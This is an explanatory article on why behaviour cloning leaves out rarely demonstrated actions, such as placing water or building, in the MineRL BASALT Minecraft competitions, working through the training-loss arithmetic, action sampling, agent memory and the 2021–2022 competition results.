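# Why behaviour cloning fails on rarely demonstrated behaviours: building things in Minecraft

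## Behaviour cloning and the Minecraft building tasks

Behaviour cloning teaches a computer agent a task by having it copy people. Someone records people doing the task, and a training program adjusts the agent until it predicts, moment by moment, what the person in the recording did next. Agents that learn this way reproduce people's most common actions but often leave out the few that complete the task.

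One task in a 2021 Minecraft competition was to make a waterfall and take a picture of it. The organisers cloned an agent from recordings of people doing this. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) reports that the agent did not usually make a waterfall, but approached existing ones, presumably to photograph them. The organisers said this happened because placing the water makes up a tiny fraction of the actions in the recordings. The competition's page on AIcrowd, the platform that hosted it, gives the same explanation and adds that people spent most of their time getting around the hills.

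Both statements are informal. The organisers gave no count of how often people placed water, ran no experiment to isolate the cause, and qualified their explanation with "presumably". They observed the omission, but their explanation for it is a hypothesis, though one from people who knew the data well.

### What behaviour cloning optimises

A *policy* is the rule that turns what an agent observes into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. Here the policy is a neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers (its weights). A *demonstration* is a recording of a human doing the task, stored as pairs of observations and actions. Each pair is a *step*. Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so a minute of play contains 1,200 steps. A *rollout* is an episode in which the trained policy acts by itself.

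Behaviour cloning is supervised learning of a policy. In supervised learning a program sees many questions with their correct answers and learns to predict the answers. Here each question is an observation, and the "correct" answer is whatever the demonstrator did at that step. Training looks for the weights that make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

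- $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network.
- $N$ is the number of steps in all the demonstrations together, and $i$ counts through them.
- $o_i$ is the observation at step $i$, and $a_i$ is the action that the demonstrator took there.
- $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives to that action when it has that observation.
- $-\log$ turns the probability into a penalty. With the natural logarithm, a probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs about 0.69 and 0.01 costs about 4.6.

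So $L$ is the average penalty per step. A step on which the player walked uphill has the same weight, $1/N$, as the step on which the player placed the water. No term in the formula depends on whether there was a waterfall at the end. The formula also doesn't account for what a step leads to. If the policy uses only the current observation, shuffling all the steps of all the demonstrations together would not change $L$.

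An action in Minecraft has several parts, because a player can walk, jump and turn the camera at the same time. The network has to assign probabilities to key presses, which are on or off, and to camera movements, which can take any angle. According to AIcrowd, the organisers replaced the continuous camera angles with a few discrete up/down and left/right choices, so that the log probabilities for the camera would be on a scale comparable with the others. Their cloned agent was otherwise about as simple as possible. They meant it as a *baseline*, a starting point for competitors to improve on.

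### The four tasks

Minecraft is a game in which players explore a landscape of cubic blocks that they can break, carry and place. MineRL is software that lets a program play it. The MineRL Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks (MineRL BASALT) was a competition at NeurIPS 2021, a machine learning conference. The organisers set four tasks.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Starting items |
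|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | Start on a plain, explore, and end the episode inside a natural cave | A snowball |
| Make a waterfall | Start in steep hills, create a waterfall, move to a good viewpoint and take a "picture" | Two water buckets, a snowball, a stone pickaxe, a stone shovel, 20 cobblestone blocks |
| Build an animal pen | Fence in two animals of one kind beside a village house | 64 fence posts, 64 gates, food for luring animals, a snowball |
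| Build a village house | Add a house in the style of the village, then turn around slowly to show its walls and roof | Many kinds of building block, a stone pickaxe, a stone axe, a snowball |

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains that the cave task was meant to be the easiest and the house task the hardest. Competitors submitted a separate agent for each task, and the organisers trained a separate baseline on each task's demonstrations. The waterfall agent had therefore learned only from waterfall demonstrations, so confusion with the cave-finding task cannot explain the missing waterfall.

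According to MineRL's *General Information*, the agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels at each step, along with a count of the items it carries and the name of the item in its hand. It responds with some combination of walking, jumping, sneaking, sprinting, attacking, turning the camera, equipping an item and pressing "use". There is no separate button for placing water, so the agent has to equip a water bucket, point the camera at a suitable block and press "use". Pressing "use" with the snowball in hand throws it and ends the episode. In the waterfall task, the throw also counts as taking the photograph, and the judges look at whatever the agent was facing at that moment. Placing the water and throwing the snowball, the two events that decide the task, therefore depend on the same button and differ in what the agent is holding.

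(The sources disagree about the water. MineRL lists one bucket where the organisers and AIcrowd's *MakeWaterfall* have two. It hardly matters, because one bucket is enough for a large waterfall in Minecraft, and the second only gives the player an endless supply.)

The baseline used only the picture and ignored the list of items that the game also supplied. It had no memory, so each decision depended on the current picture alone. AIcrowd points out that an agent looking at a waterfall can therefore hardly know whether it made that waterfall or the landscape came with it. This suggests another explanation for the agent's behaviour. In the demonstrations, a waterfall often fills the picture after the player has placed the water, when all that remains is to find a viewpoint and throw the snowball. A policy without memory receives much the same picture when it comes across a natural waterfall,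 so it may be accurately copying the last part of the demonstrations but skipping the middle. Nobody seems to have tested this. It is compatible with the organisers' explanation, since a policy that rarely places water will mostly meet natural waterfalls.

### No reward, and few demonstrations

Many game-playing agents learn from a *reward*, a number that the game or a programmer supplies when the agent does well. The BASALT tasks deliberately have no reward. The waterfall in AIcrowd's *MakeWaterfall* should be "beautiful". The house in AIcrowd's *BuildVillageHouse* should match the style of a village whose surroundings vary at random, and should stand in an appropriate place, such as beside the path. In AIcrowd's *CreateVillageAnimalPen*, the agent must not harm the village, and taking animals from existing pens counts as harm. It would be hard to write a program that checks any of this.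 The organisers had people watch videos of two agents doing the same task and pick the better one, then used many such judgments to compute a skill rating for each agent.

Minecraft also provides little feedback about the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that fails to take the winning actions gets stuck or dies, and Shah and colleagues observed in their proposal that even agents driven purely by curiosity can score well in them. They chose Minecraft partly because it lacks this property. An agent that walks past waterfalls for a whole episode receives no penalty or other sign that anything is missing. Competitors could add other kinds of human feedback, but the cloned baseline could learn about the goal only from the demonstrations.

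There were few demonstrations of the building tasks, 40 to 80 per task according to AIcrowd. Some ran longer than the time an agent would have for the same task.

### Two kinds of rarity

"Rare" can mean two things here, and the difference decides which remedies have a chance of working.

Placing the water is *rare within demonstrations*. Practically every successful demonstration of the waterfall task contains it, but it takes up very few of the steps. The organisers published no figures on this for 2021, but they ran the same four tasks again in 2022 with a far larger set of recordings, and *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements of those. The 2022 set has 4,176 waterfall episodes with an average length of 84 seconds, or 1,680 steps. Players clicked the right mouse button, which places things, about 20 to 40 times per episode. If each click takes one step,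 that is 1 to 2 per cent of the steps, and most of those clicks probably placed ordinary blocks, since a single bucket of water is enough. Placing the water once, in one step, would take up about 0.06 per cent of an average episode. Holding the button down for a few steps or placing water more than once would raise that figure somewhat, but it would still be tiny.

If the 2021 players worked at roughly that pace, then 40 to 80 waterfall demonstrations contain between 67,000 and 134,000 steps. Perhaps one or two hundred of those steps at most show someone placing water. The snowball throw is just as rare, happening once at the end of a complete demonstration.

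Other behaviours are *rare across demonstrations*, meaning that only a few recordings contain them at all. The house task involves many of these. Villages come in several types (plains, savannah, taiga and desert), each with its own materials, and the agent starts in one at random. If the 2021 house demonstrations were spread evenly over the four types, each type would have 10 to 20 demonstrations, and a roof shape that one player in five chose for a desert village would appear in two to four recordings. In 2022, as Milani and colleagues record, the organisers told players that they need not copy an existing house exactly and that slight deviations within the style were more interesting. These instructions make the dataset more varied, but may leave even fewer examples of any particular way of finishing a roof.

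The house has the first kind of rarity too. The average house demonstration from 2022 lasted 391 seconds, or 7,820 steps, and included around 180 right clicks, so under the same assumption, placing blocks takes up about 2 per cent of the steps. But a house takes well over a hundred placements, each in a position that depends on the earlier ones, whereas one well-aimed use of a bucket can produce a waterfall.

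More ordinary recordings help much more when a behaviour has few examples than when it takes up a small share of the steps. Ten times as many desert houses would mean something like 20 to 40 examples of that roof instead of two to four, which could be the difference between memorising and learning. Ten times as many waterfall demonstrations would contain ten times as many placements of water, but these would still be about one in 1,680 steps, so their weight in $L$, which is an average over steps, would stay about the same.

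Some behaviours are rare in both senses, and the most important is repairing a mistake. The 2022 instructions allowed players to break blocks they had misplaced, which they could do with the stone pickaxe they started with. But experienced players misplace few blocks, each player makes mistakes in different places, and a repair takes only seconds. A cloned agent probably needs to make repairs far more often than the people it learned from. *Behavioral Cloning (BC)*, by the developers of the open-source library imitation, cautions that a cloned policy often generalises poorly and does not recover well from errors.

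The general name for this difficulty is *distribution shift*, the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it acts. An agent that misplaces one block of a wall soon faces a wall that no demonstrator built, and the demonstrations don't show what to do next.

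## What cloned agents did when they had to build

Shah and colleagues suspected that their cloned agent seldom made waterfalls because placing water is rare in the recordings. Judges in the competition compared cloned agents with agents that people had partly programmed by hand. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much the missing actions hurt the cloned agents' performance on the waterfall task and on the harder task of building a house.

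### The 2021 scores

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks, and the organisers added their baseline. Judges chose between pairs of videos, and the organisers used TrueSkill, a rating system from online gaming, to turn those choices into scores. TrueSkill gives each agent an estimated skill and a standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate. For each task, the organisers then subtracted the average score, so that 0 means an average entry, and divided by the spread of the scores if it was greater than 1.

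On the house task, the eleven scores that Shah and colleagues give in their retrospective range from -0.12 to 0.18. The standard deviation for a single entry was typically around 0.7, more than twice the gap between the best and worst scores. Both figures are on the same scale, because the house scores were too close together for the division to apply. The cloned baseline came last, but its rank means very little with that much uncertainty.

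Equal scores could mean that every agent built a decent house or that none did, and the leaderboard included no human players for comparison. Shah and colleagues read the scores as a lack of progress, which is almost certainly right. The entries were also less varied than the number of teams suggests, since all but about five teams modified or extended the organisers' cloning code. The judges often saw no difference between agents. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of draws in 2021 at 80 per cent.

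The waterfall scores look quite different. A team called KAIROS, which also won the competition overall, scored 2.81. The next best team, obsidian, whose agent had a memory and a rule for when to stop, scored 0.21, and the baseline scored -0.43. KAIROS's designers wrote a script for placing water, so its agent did not learn to do it.

### What KAIROS learned and what it scripted

Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2022) describe the agent in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*. They had tried cloning whole tasks from the 40 to 80 demonstrations and got poor policies, so they split each task into sub-tasks. They trained the agent to navigate, which the demonstrations covered well, and programmed the sub-tasks that had little demonstration data.

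The agent had four parts:

- **A cloned navigation policy.** The team removed every action except movement from the demonstrations before training, so this policy could not place water or blocks at all.
- **An image classifier.** People labelled 81,888 frames with descriptions such as "at the top of a mountain" or "open space", meaning a flat area of about 6 by 6 blocks. A second network learned to recognise these.
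- **A position estimate.** The rules did not let agents read their location from the game, so the software added up the agent's own movements, at 0.216 metres per step of walking. The estimate drifted whenever the agent walked against an obstacle without noticing.
- **A state machine.** This is a hand-written list of stages, with a rule for moving from each to the next.

In the waterfall task, the cloned policy walked until the classifier reported a mountain top. A script then stacked blocks for extra height, looked down, equipped the bucket and poured the water. After that it walked away, turned round and threw the snowball.

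To build the house, the agent used its policy to look for open ground, then replayed the key presses and camera movements that a human player had made while building a house in one of the demonstrations. The replay involved no learning. The agent started with materials for every type of village, so the replay could run anywhere, but it presumably produced much the same house each time.

The team compared this hybrid with three alternatives. One was an agent cloned from the demonstrations alone. Another, which they called "engineered", kept the classifier, the position estimate and the scripts but replaced the cloned navigation with random movement. The third was human play, taken from the competition's own demonstrations. Seven raters made 268 judgments between pairs of videos, with the option of choosing neither. These are the TrueSkill scores for which agent did the task best, with their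 standard deviations:

| Task | Cloned | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 24.32 ± 1.27 | 24.29 ± 1.21 | 25.14 ± 1.19 | 32.90 ± 1.52 |
| Make a waterfall | 15.16 ± 2.10 | 23.16 ± 1.60 | 26.53 ± 1.39 | 24.39 ± 1.62 |
| Build an animal pen | 21.87 ± 1.94 | 23.56 ± 1.38 | 26.49 ± 1.48 | 33.89 ± 1.73 |
| Build a village house | 19.83 ± 1.92 | 25.81 ± 1.66 | 23.81 ± 1.55 | 39.05 ± 2.53 |

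At first sight, these results fit the organisers' explanation. The cloned agent matched the engineered one at finding a cave, which requires no building. It fell 8 points behind on the waterfall and 6 on the house, where people had scripted the rare actions for the engineered agent.

On the cave task, where the two agents tied, the engineered agent wandered at random until its classifier detected a cave. The cloned agent therefore did only as well as random wandering with a good stopping rule. When raters compared the two directly, they preferred the engineered agent 33.3 per cent of the time and the cloned one 22.2 per cent, and otherwise chose neither. Both did far worse than the human players. The tie therefore doesn't show that cloning had mastered navigation and lacked only the building.

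The pen doesn't quite fit the pattern either. Building a fence takes many placements, yet the cloned agent scored only 1.7 points below the engineered one, well within the uncertainty. Perhaps the gap is small because scripting the fence solves only part of the task. The agent also has to find two animals of the same kind and lead them back, using a map that drifts.

On the waterfall task, the hybrid scored higher than the humans, and raters preferred it in 70 per cent of the direct comparisons. Goecks and colleagues explain that the players in the recordings were not always able or willing to do the task as described. The cloned baseline learned from the same pool of recordings. If some of those players never made a proper waterfall, then the agent was partly copying people who had not placed the water, an action that was already rare within the other 2021 demonstrations.

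The house result is weaker than the waterfall result. The competition's judges gave the KAIROS agent -0.06 and the baseline -0.12, which is effectively no difference, while the team's raters put the hybrid 4 points above the cloned agent. On the waterfall, both groups of judges placed the KAIROS agent far ahead. A replayed house is also much worse than a good one, given the human score of 39.05. The replay doesn't respond to the state of the blocks, so if the ground slopes or the first block lands one space off, every later key press is slightly wrong. The engineered agent's lead over the hybrid on this task is probably noise, since both replayed a human's building and differed only in how they looked for a site.

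Goecks and colleagues also had raters judge which agent behaved more like a human. On the house task, the cloned agent, which had learned everything from people, scored lowest at 16.04, compared with 27.42 for the engineered agent and 39.61 for the humans.

These results don't isolate the effect of the action's rarity. Besides the scripts for building, the cloned agent lacked the classifier, the position estimate and a script that got the other agents out of water when they fell in. Any of these could account for part of the gap. The samples are also small, since 268 judgments over four tasks and six pairings come to about 11 for each pairing on each task. Neither the organisers nor KAIROS ran a direct test, which would train the same network several times on demonstrations that differ only in how many of their steps show water being placed. The comparison supports only the narrower claim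 that an agent with a scripted pour made much better waterfalls than an agent that had to learn the pour from a few dozen recordings.

### Ten times as many houses

If the trouble in 2021 was simply a shortage of demonstrations, the 2022 competition should have gone a long way towards curing it. Its recordings are part of BEDD, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, in which Milani and colleagues count 13,928 videos, containing 26 million pairs of images and actions in 361 hours of play. (The competition's retrospective speaks of over 600 hours, but the later count is the more detailed one.)

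BEDD includes 778 episodes of the house task, totalling 85 hours. That is roughly ten to twenty times as many demonstrations as in 2021, and the new ones were also more reliable. In 92 per cent of them, the player ended the episode deliberately rather than dying or running out of time. BEDD counts this as success, although nobody checked every house.

The new baseline also had the advantage of starting from VPT, a large network that OpenAI had already trained to imitate Minecraft videos from the internet. The organisers fine-tuned VPT, meaning they trained it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Since the baseline had both more demonstrations and this earlier training, an improvement would have been hard to attribute to either one, but a continued failure is easier to interpret because both changes should have helped.

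The house scores were as follows, with the cave and the waterfall for comparison:

| Agent | Method | Cave | Waterfall | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | Human play | 1.94 and 2.52 | 1.94 and 2.42 | 2.28 and 2.34 |
| GoUp (1st) | Learned movement and recognition, scripted building | 0.31 | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | Copying from the most similar recording | 0.56 | -0.10 | 0.04 |
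| voggite (3rd) | Cloning with extra weight on rare actions, plus hand-coded triggers | 0.21 | 0.43 | -0.18 |
| Baseline | Cloning | -0.43 | -0.23 | -0.42 |
| Random agent | Random actions | -1.80 | -1.29 | -1.16 |

The cloned baseline clearly did better than random key presses. But on the house task its score was only about a fifth of the way from the random agent's to the humans', compared with about a third on the cave task. Of the eleven teams that Milani and colleagues list in the retrospective, only one scored lower on the house. TrueSkill scores are comparable only among agents that were judged together, so the baseline's drop from -0.12 in 2021 to -0.42 is not evidence that cloning got worse.

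The organisers' description of the videos is more informative than the scores. They write that all the 2022 entries could find their way around the world, and that the entries differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and whether their actions were coherent. Pre-training and a much larger dataset seem to have taught the agents to walk, which is what most of the recordings show, but not much about how to build. Some of the baseline's lead over the random agent may also reflect sensible walking rather than building, because judges can prefer a player that crosses a village competently to one that flails about.

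How often the baseline finished a house is unknown. The judges in 2022 compared pairs of videos, and the only yes-or-no question they answered on the house task was whether the player had harmed the village. Otherwise they judged which of the two players had done better, for instance whose structure looked more like a house or whose blocks better suited the village. They called 44 per cent of the house comparisons a draw.

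GoUp won the house task by a wide margin, again by scripting the building. Its designers wrote separate routines for pillars, walls and doors. Unlike the KAIROS replay, these routines responded to what the agent saw. The software identified which stage the house had reached, ran the routine for that stage, and used straight lines in the image to correct the agent's heading. Before building began, another script checked that the ground was flat, levelled it by digging or adding blocks if necessary, and moved the agent to a new site if that failed. The learned parts found the site and controlled the agent's walking.

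Even so, GoUp scored more than a point below the weaker human on the house. A script can guarantee that an agent performs a rare action without ensuring that it does so well. In BEDD's waterfall judgments, for example, GoUp's agent made waterfalls about as reliably as people did, but it was much worse at choosing a location and taking a good picture.

KAIROS entered again in 2022 with an agent that learned from demonstrations and from people's preferences between videos. It scored -0.36 on the house and -0.32 on the waterfall, close to the cloned baseline on both. This suggests that much of the team's 2021 waterfall score came from the scripts, although the learning method also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing them.

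In 2023, after the two competitions, Milani and colleagues concluded that no agent had matched human performance on these tasks. The scores are for agents from 2021 and 2022 and can't be used to judge what an agent trained on human play can build in 2026.

### Copying the nearest recording

UniTeam's agent is the most useful of the 2022 entries for understanding why cloning fails, because it imitates people without minimising an average penalty over steps. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works.

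Before the agent plays, VPT converts each moment of the demonstrations into a list of 1,024 numbers, which depends on the current image and the recent past. During play, VPT does the same for the agent's own situation. The agent then looks for the stored moment with the smallest distance

$$d(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{1024} |x_k - y_k|$$

where $x$ is the list for the agent's situation, $y$ is the list for a stored moment, and $k$ counts through the numbers. Once it has found the nearest moment, it does what the demonstrator did next, one step at a time. After every step it recalculates the distance between its own situation and the corresponding point in the recording. When the two have drifted too far apart, or after 128 steps (6.4 seconds), it searches again.

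This method can copy even rare actions. If the agent reaches a situation very like the one in which a player emptied a bucket, it will empty its bucket too, even if no other recording contains that action. Malato and colleagues make this argument about the key press that ends an episode, which happens at most once per demonstration. They expected cloned agents to ignore or misuse it, so they removed it for every agent in their own cave-finding tests.

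In those tests, each agent had 100 demonstrations to learn or copy from. An attempt counted as a success if the agent stayed in a cave for more than five seconds, according to an image classifier. The search agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time, and three sizes of VPT fine-tuned by cloning succeeded 15, 25 and 30 per cent of the time. The cloned agents often began by chopping down a tree, which has nothing to do with caves. Malato and colleagues attributed this to VPT's earlier training on obtaining diamonds, where gathering wood is the first stage, and to the small number of cave recordings used for fine-tuning.

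*Zero-Shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2024) reports revised success rates on the cave task of 43.3 per cent for the search agent and 28.3, 33.4 and 23.5 per cent for the three cloned agents. The largest cloned model went from best of the three to worst, and its success rate varied by about 15 percentage points between runs. The search agent does seem better than the cloned agents, but the ranking among the cloned agents seems unreliable. There are no equivalent figures for building because the cave task was the only one where the team could check success automatically with enough confidence.

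In the competition, UniTeam scored 0.04 on the house, second only to GoUp and clearly above the baseline's -0.42. On the waterfall it scored only -0.10, against the baseline's -0.23. If the low weight of rare actions in the training loss were the whole problem, UniTeam, which doesn't use that loss, should have done much better on the waterfall, where a single well-aimed action makes most of the difference. It may seldom have reached a situation that resembled the moment before a pour. Walking also dominates the stored recordings, as it does the training loss, so the nearest match will usually show someone walking.

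Matching is even harder when the agent has to build a house. The average house demonstration lasts 7,820 steps, so an agent that follows any one recording for at most 128 steps needs at least 62 successful matches in a row to finish a build of that length. Each match has to come from a recording of a house at the same stage, in the same style and seen from a similar angle. In the cave tests, Malato and colleagues sometimes saw their agent face a cave, turn away, and come back a few seconds later after a new search had picked a better recording. Such a switch does little harm when the task is to walk into a cave, but when the agent is halfway through building a wall, it continues with actions meant for a different house.

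## How the training loss treats an action that is almost never taken

UniTeam's poor waterfall score suggests that averaging the loss over steps isn't the only reason for the missing waterfalls. But averaging affects every ordinary cloned policy, and a small invented example can show how much.

Suppose a demonstration lasts 3,000 steps, or two and a half minutes, and the player places water at only one of them. If we ignore every other action to keep the arithmetic simple, the policy only has to decide at each step whether to place water.

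One policy has learned only the base rate, meaning how often the action happens overall. It gives "yes" a probability of 1 in 3,000 at every step, whatever is in the picture. Another policy recognises the exact moment and gives "yes" a probability of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The second policy has a loss of zero. The first pays a large penalty at the step with the water and a very small one at each of the others:

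$$-\ln\frac{1}{3000} - 2999\,\ln\left(1-\frac{1}{3000}\right) \approx 8.0 + 1.0 = 9.0$$

These penalties are in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. The loss $L$ is an average over steps, so a penalty of 9 nats in a 3,000-step episode adds only 9/3,000 = 0.003 nats to it. A policy can lower $L$ by at most this amount by learning when to place the water.

### Why there is so little pressure to learn the moment

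If the policy raised the probability it gives to the player's ordinary walking movements from 50 to 51 per cent at every step, the loss would fall by about 59 nats per episode. Nobody watching the agent would notice the change, but it would reduce the loss more than six times as much as learning when to use the water.

A change of 0.003 in the loss is also hard to see in a real training run. In *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning*, Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (2020) describe an agent they cloned for an earlier competition, in which agents collected materials and crafted tools on the way to a diamond. Over the last tenth of training, their loss averaged 1.505, with a standard deviation of 0.028. The 0.003 that could be gained by learning when to pour is about a ninth of that standard deviation. Their task was different and their loss covered ten separate decisions, so the comparison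 only gives a sense of scale.

Training changes the weights a little at a time. Each step with water pushes up the policy's estimated probability of placing water, and each step without water pushes it down, in proportion to how wrong the estimate was. When the estimate equals the base rate of 1 in 3,000, these pushes cancel, because the one step with water pushes up by 2,999/3,000 and the 2,999 others push down by 1/3,000 each. A policy can reach this point without using the image. After that, it can improve only by distinguishing steps with water from steps without, and steps with water are rare in training. Kanervisto and colleagues used batches of 32 steps, of which about one in 94 would contain a placement of water.

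The training loss still puts weak pressure on the policy to learn when to take the rare action. Narrowing the timing to the correct three-second window (60 steps) cuts the policy's loss from 9.0 nats to 5.1, and each further halving of the window reduces it by roughly another 0.7. With enough training, a large network will usually achieve these reductions too, if the image contains the necessary information. Giving rare actions more weight in the loss would make the reductions larger.

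### Rare actions are not simply ignored

People often explain the missing waterfall by saying that cloning ignores rare actions. The formula doesn't support this. Take $n$ steps that look identical to the policy, and suppose that the player placed water at $k$ of them. If the policy gives placing water the probability $p$, these steps add

$$-k \ln p - (n-k)\ln(1-p)$$

to the total loss, and this is smallest when $p = k/n$. A policy that minimised the loss perfectly would therefore place water exactly as often as people do in situations that look the same to it. If it gave the action a probability of zero, its penalty would be infinite the first time a player took it.

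Whether the agent then places any water depends on how the software turns probabilities into actions. It can *sample*, which means drawing an action at random according to the probabilities, or it can always take the likeliest action. The difference is enormous in the invented example:

| What the policy has learned | Loss per episode (nats) | Loss per step | Episodes with water, sampling | Episodes with water, likeliest action |
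|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never to place water (1 in a million at every step) | 13.8 | 0.0046 | 0.3% | None |
| The base rate (1 in 3,000 at every step) | 9.0 | 0.0030 | 63% | None |
| The right three seconds (1 in 60 during them, otherwise 0) | 5.1 | 0.0017 | 64% | None |
| The exact step | 0 | 0 | All | All |

A policy that places water with probability 1/3000 at each of 3,000 steps does so at least once in $1-(1-1/3000)^{3000}$, or 63 per cent, of episodes. On average it places water once per episode, as the player does, but it places none in 37 per cent of episodes and places it two or more times in 26 per cent. It also picks the moment at random, so most of the water goes wherever the agent happens to be looking. An agent that always takes the most likely action places water only when the policy gives that action a probability above 50 per cent. Even a policy that has narrowed the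 moment down to the right three seconds gives it a probability far below that.

The organisers' explanation, that the action is rare, can account for the missing waterfall only in combination with something else, such as how the software picked actions or the situations the agent got into. If their baseline sampled its actions and had learned only the base rate, it would have poured water in most episodes, and on steep hills some of that water would have made a waterfall by luck. If it always took the most likely action, it would have left the waterfall out. It is unclear from AIcrowd's description of the baseline which it did.

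Kanervisto and colleagues expected their agent to neglect crafting and placing, since in one of their datasets the player crafted nothing by hand on 99.93 per cent of the steps and placed nothing on 99.52 per cent. They had three trained agents play 20 games and looked at the probability the agents gave each rare action on the steps where it was possible. Crafting a wooden pickaxe makes up about 0.01 per cent of the data, yet on these steps the agents consistently gave it a probability above 50 per cent. The formula predicts this if people who can make a pickaxe usually do so at once.

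The crafting table, a block that players need for making most tools, went less well. The agents gathered wood and made the table reliably, but rarely put it down, even when they needed it for the next tool. When the team scripted the crafting actions, the three agents' scores rose by 30, 37 and 92 per cent. Being rare therefore doesn't determine whether an agent learns an action. It probably helped that this network received the list of items the agent was carrying, which shows directly when a pickaxe is possible. (The team also told the network to treat every label as slightly uncertain. This raises the probability of rare actions a little, but nowhere near 50 per cent.)

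### What the example leaves out

A real placement involves equipping, aiming and pressing "use", which the example reduces to one yes-or-no choice. Real waterfall demonstrations are also shorter than the example's, averaging 1,680 steps in the 2022 recordings. Using that length lowers the loss at the base rate from 9.0 nats to 8.4 and raises the loss per step from 0.003 to 0.005, but the conclusion stays the same.

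Treating the action as a single choice is a more serious simplification. Many networks predict each key separately, and the software then samples each key independently. Suppose pouring water required pressing two keys at the same step, and the player never pressed either key at any other time. A policy that pressed each key at its demonstrated rate of 1 in 3,000 steps would press both together about once in 9 million steps, or once in 3,000 episodes. A policy that predicted the pair as one action would pour about once per episode.

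In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem in the network that the 2022 baseline started from. They imagine that half the players walk forward while attacking, and the other half step left while dropping an item. A network that predicts the four keys separately can do no better than give each a probability of 50 per cent. If it samples them independently, it reproduces one of the two human combinations only one time in eight. The rest of the time it presses some other combination of keys, or none.

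They replaced the separate keys with one choice among 8,641 combinations, plus a second choice for the camera's direction. The two versions collected and crafted items at fairly similar rates, but the version with separate keys did nothing far more often, even though the team had removed every idle step from the training data. So predicting keys separately distorts behaviour, but this comparison doesn't show that it prevents rare achievements.

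The figure of one in 3,000 episodes is too pessimistic for the waterfall, because the bucket stays in the agent's hand once equipped. The agent can equip the bucket and use it later, as long as it doesn't switch to another item in between. Predicting each key separately also does harm only when the policy is uncertain about when to press it.

### When the picture doesn't show the moment

The best probability in the formula, $k/n$, depends on which steps look identical to the policy. If a player stands on a ledge for three seconds before pouring and the picture doesn't change, even a perfect policy without memory can only give pouring a probability of 1 in 60 at each step. Training on more demonstrations of the same kind won't reduce the remaining 5.1 nats of loss, because the picture doesn't show when the player will pour.

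This probably affected the 2021 baseline badly, because it had no memory and could hardly tell a waterfall it had made from a natural one. For either kind, the lowest loss came from predicting what players do after they have poured the water.

The baseline's input may not have shown which item the player was holding. According to Baker and colleagues, MineRL removes the bar of items and the moving hand from the picture, while their own version of the game keeps them. If that was true of the 2021 software, the picture, which was the baseline's only input, didn't show whether pressing "use" would pour water or end the episode. The item list would have shown this. It also works as a simple memory, since pouring turns a full bucket into an empty one.

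Obsidian, the team that came second in 2021, gave its agent both the item list and a memory in the form of a *recurrent network*, which carries a summary of earlier steps forward to the next decision. Shah and colleagues report that the agent learned to stay near the waterfall after placing it and then end the task, while similarly trained agents without memory wandered off. They describe this as a major difference between success and failure, and add that training on longer sequences particularly helped with the waterfall task.

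Obsidian's result calls for caution, partly because it used IQ-Learn rather than plain behaviour cloning. IQ-Learn estimates how good each action is from the demonstrations and from the agent's own practice in the game. The retrospective gives no scores for the agent without its memory, so we can't tell how much of obsidian's modest lead over the baseline on the waterfall came from memory. The benefit that Shah and colleagues describe also comes after the water is in place, and they don't say that memory made the agent more likely to pour it.

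Giving the policy memory can also make things worse. Kanervisto and colleagues left memory out because it had hurt performance in their experiments and in some earlier work. One likely reason is that players hold keys down for long stretches. Breaking a single log takes 60 consecutive steps of attacking, so a policy that can infer the previous action gets a low loss by repeating it. Repeating is wrong when the player switches from walking to pouring, but this raises the loss at only a step or two.

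Obsidian's agent also tended to end the episode too early, which is what sampling would produce. If throwing the snowball, which ends the episode, also has a probability of 1 in 3,000 at every step, half of all episodes end within about 2,080 steps. The base-rate policy will often throw before it pours any water, so it pours in 43 per cent of episodes instead of 63 per cent. An early throw does more damage than a badly timed step to the left because the agent can't undo it.

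The team therefore let the agent end an episode only when the probability of doing so exceeded a threshold. Kanervisto and colleagues similarly stopped their agent from emptying its hand during evaluation, and its results improved because it no longer put away its pickaxe by accident. A threshold on pouring water would prevent badly timed pours, but a policy whose probability of pouring never exceeded the threshold would never pour.

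### Removing the idle steps

Sampling and memory also matter for the most common action in Minecraft recordings, which is doing nothing. Baker and colleagues found that people press no key and move no mouse on 35 per cent of steps. Their cloned agent did nothing far more often, frequently on over 95 per cent of steps. It had learned to predict what people do in the situations people encounter, but it soon ended up in different ones. When an agent stands still, the next picture is almost the same as the last, so whatever made it likely to stand still is usually still present. An agent that has no memory and always takes the most likely action can stay there until something else in the scene moves.

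The usual remedy is to delete the idle steps before training. Baker and colleagues compared deleting all idle steps, only runs of at least 3, only runs of at least 21, and none. Deletion generally helped and raised every crafting rate, and deleting runs of 3 or more worked slightly better than the other settings. Obsidian and Kanervisto's team also deleted idle steps, as do Milani and colleagues in the training code for their benchmark.

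Deleting idle steps doesn't make the water much less rare. If 35 per cent of the steps in the invented demonstration were idle, deleting them would leave 1,950, and the water would go from 1 step in 3,000 to 1 in 1,950. In Kanervisto and colleagues' data, crafting also remained very rare after the deletion. Deletion mainly helps by keeping the agent moving, which gives it more chances to do something useful. But the agent can't easily learn to wait when it should, for instance while water runs down a slope.

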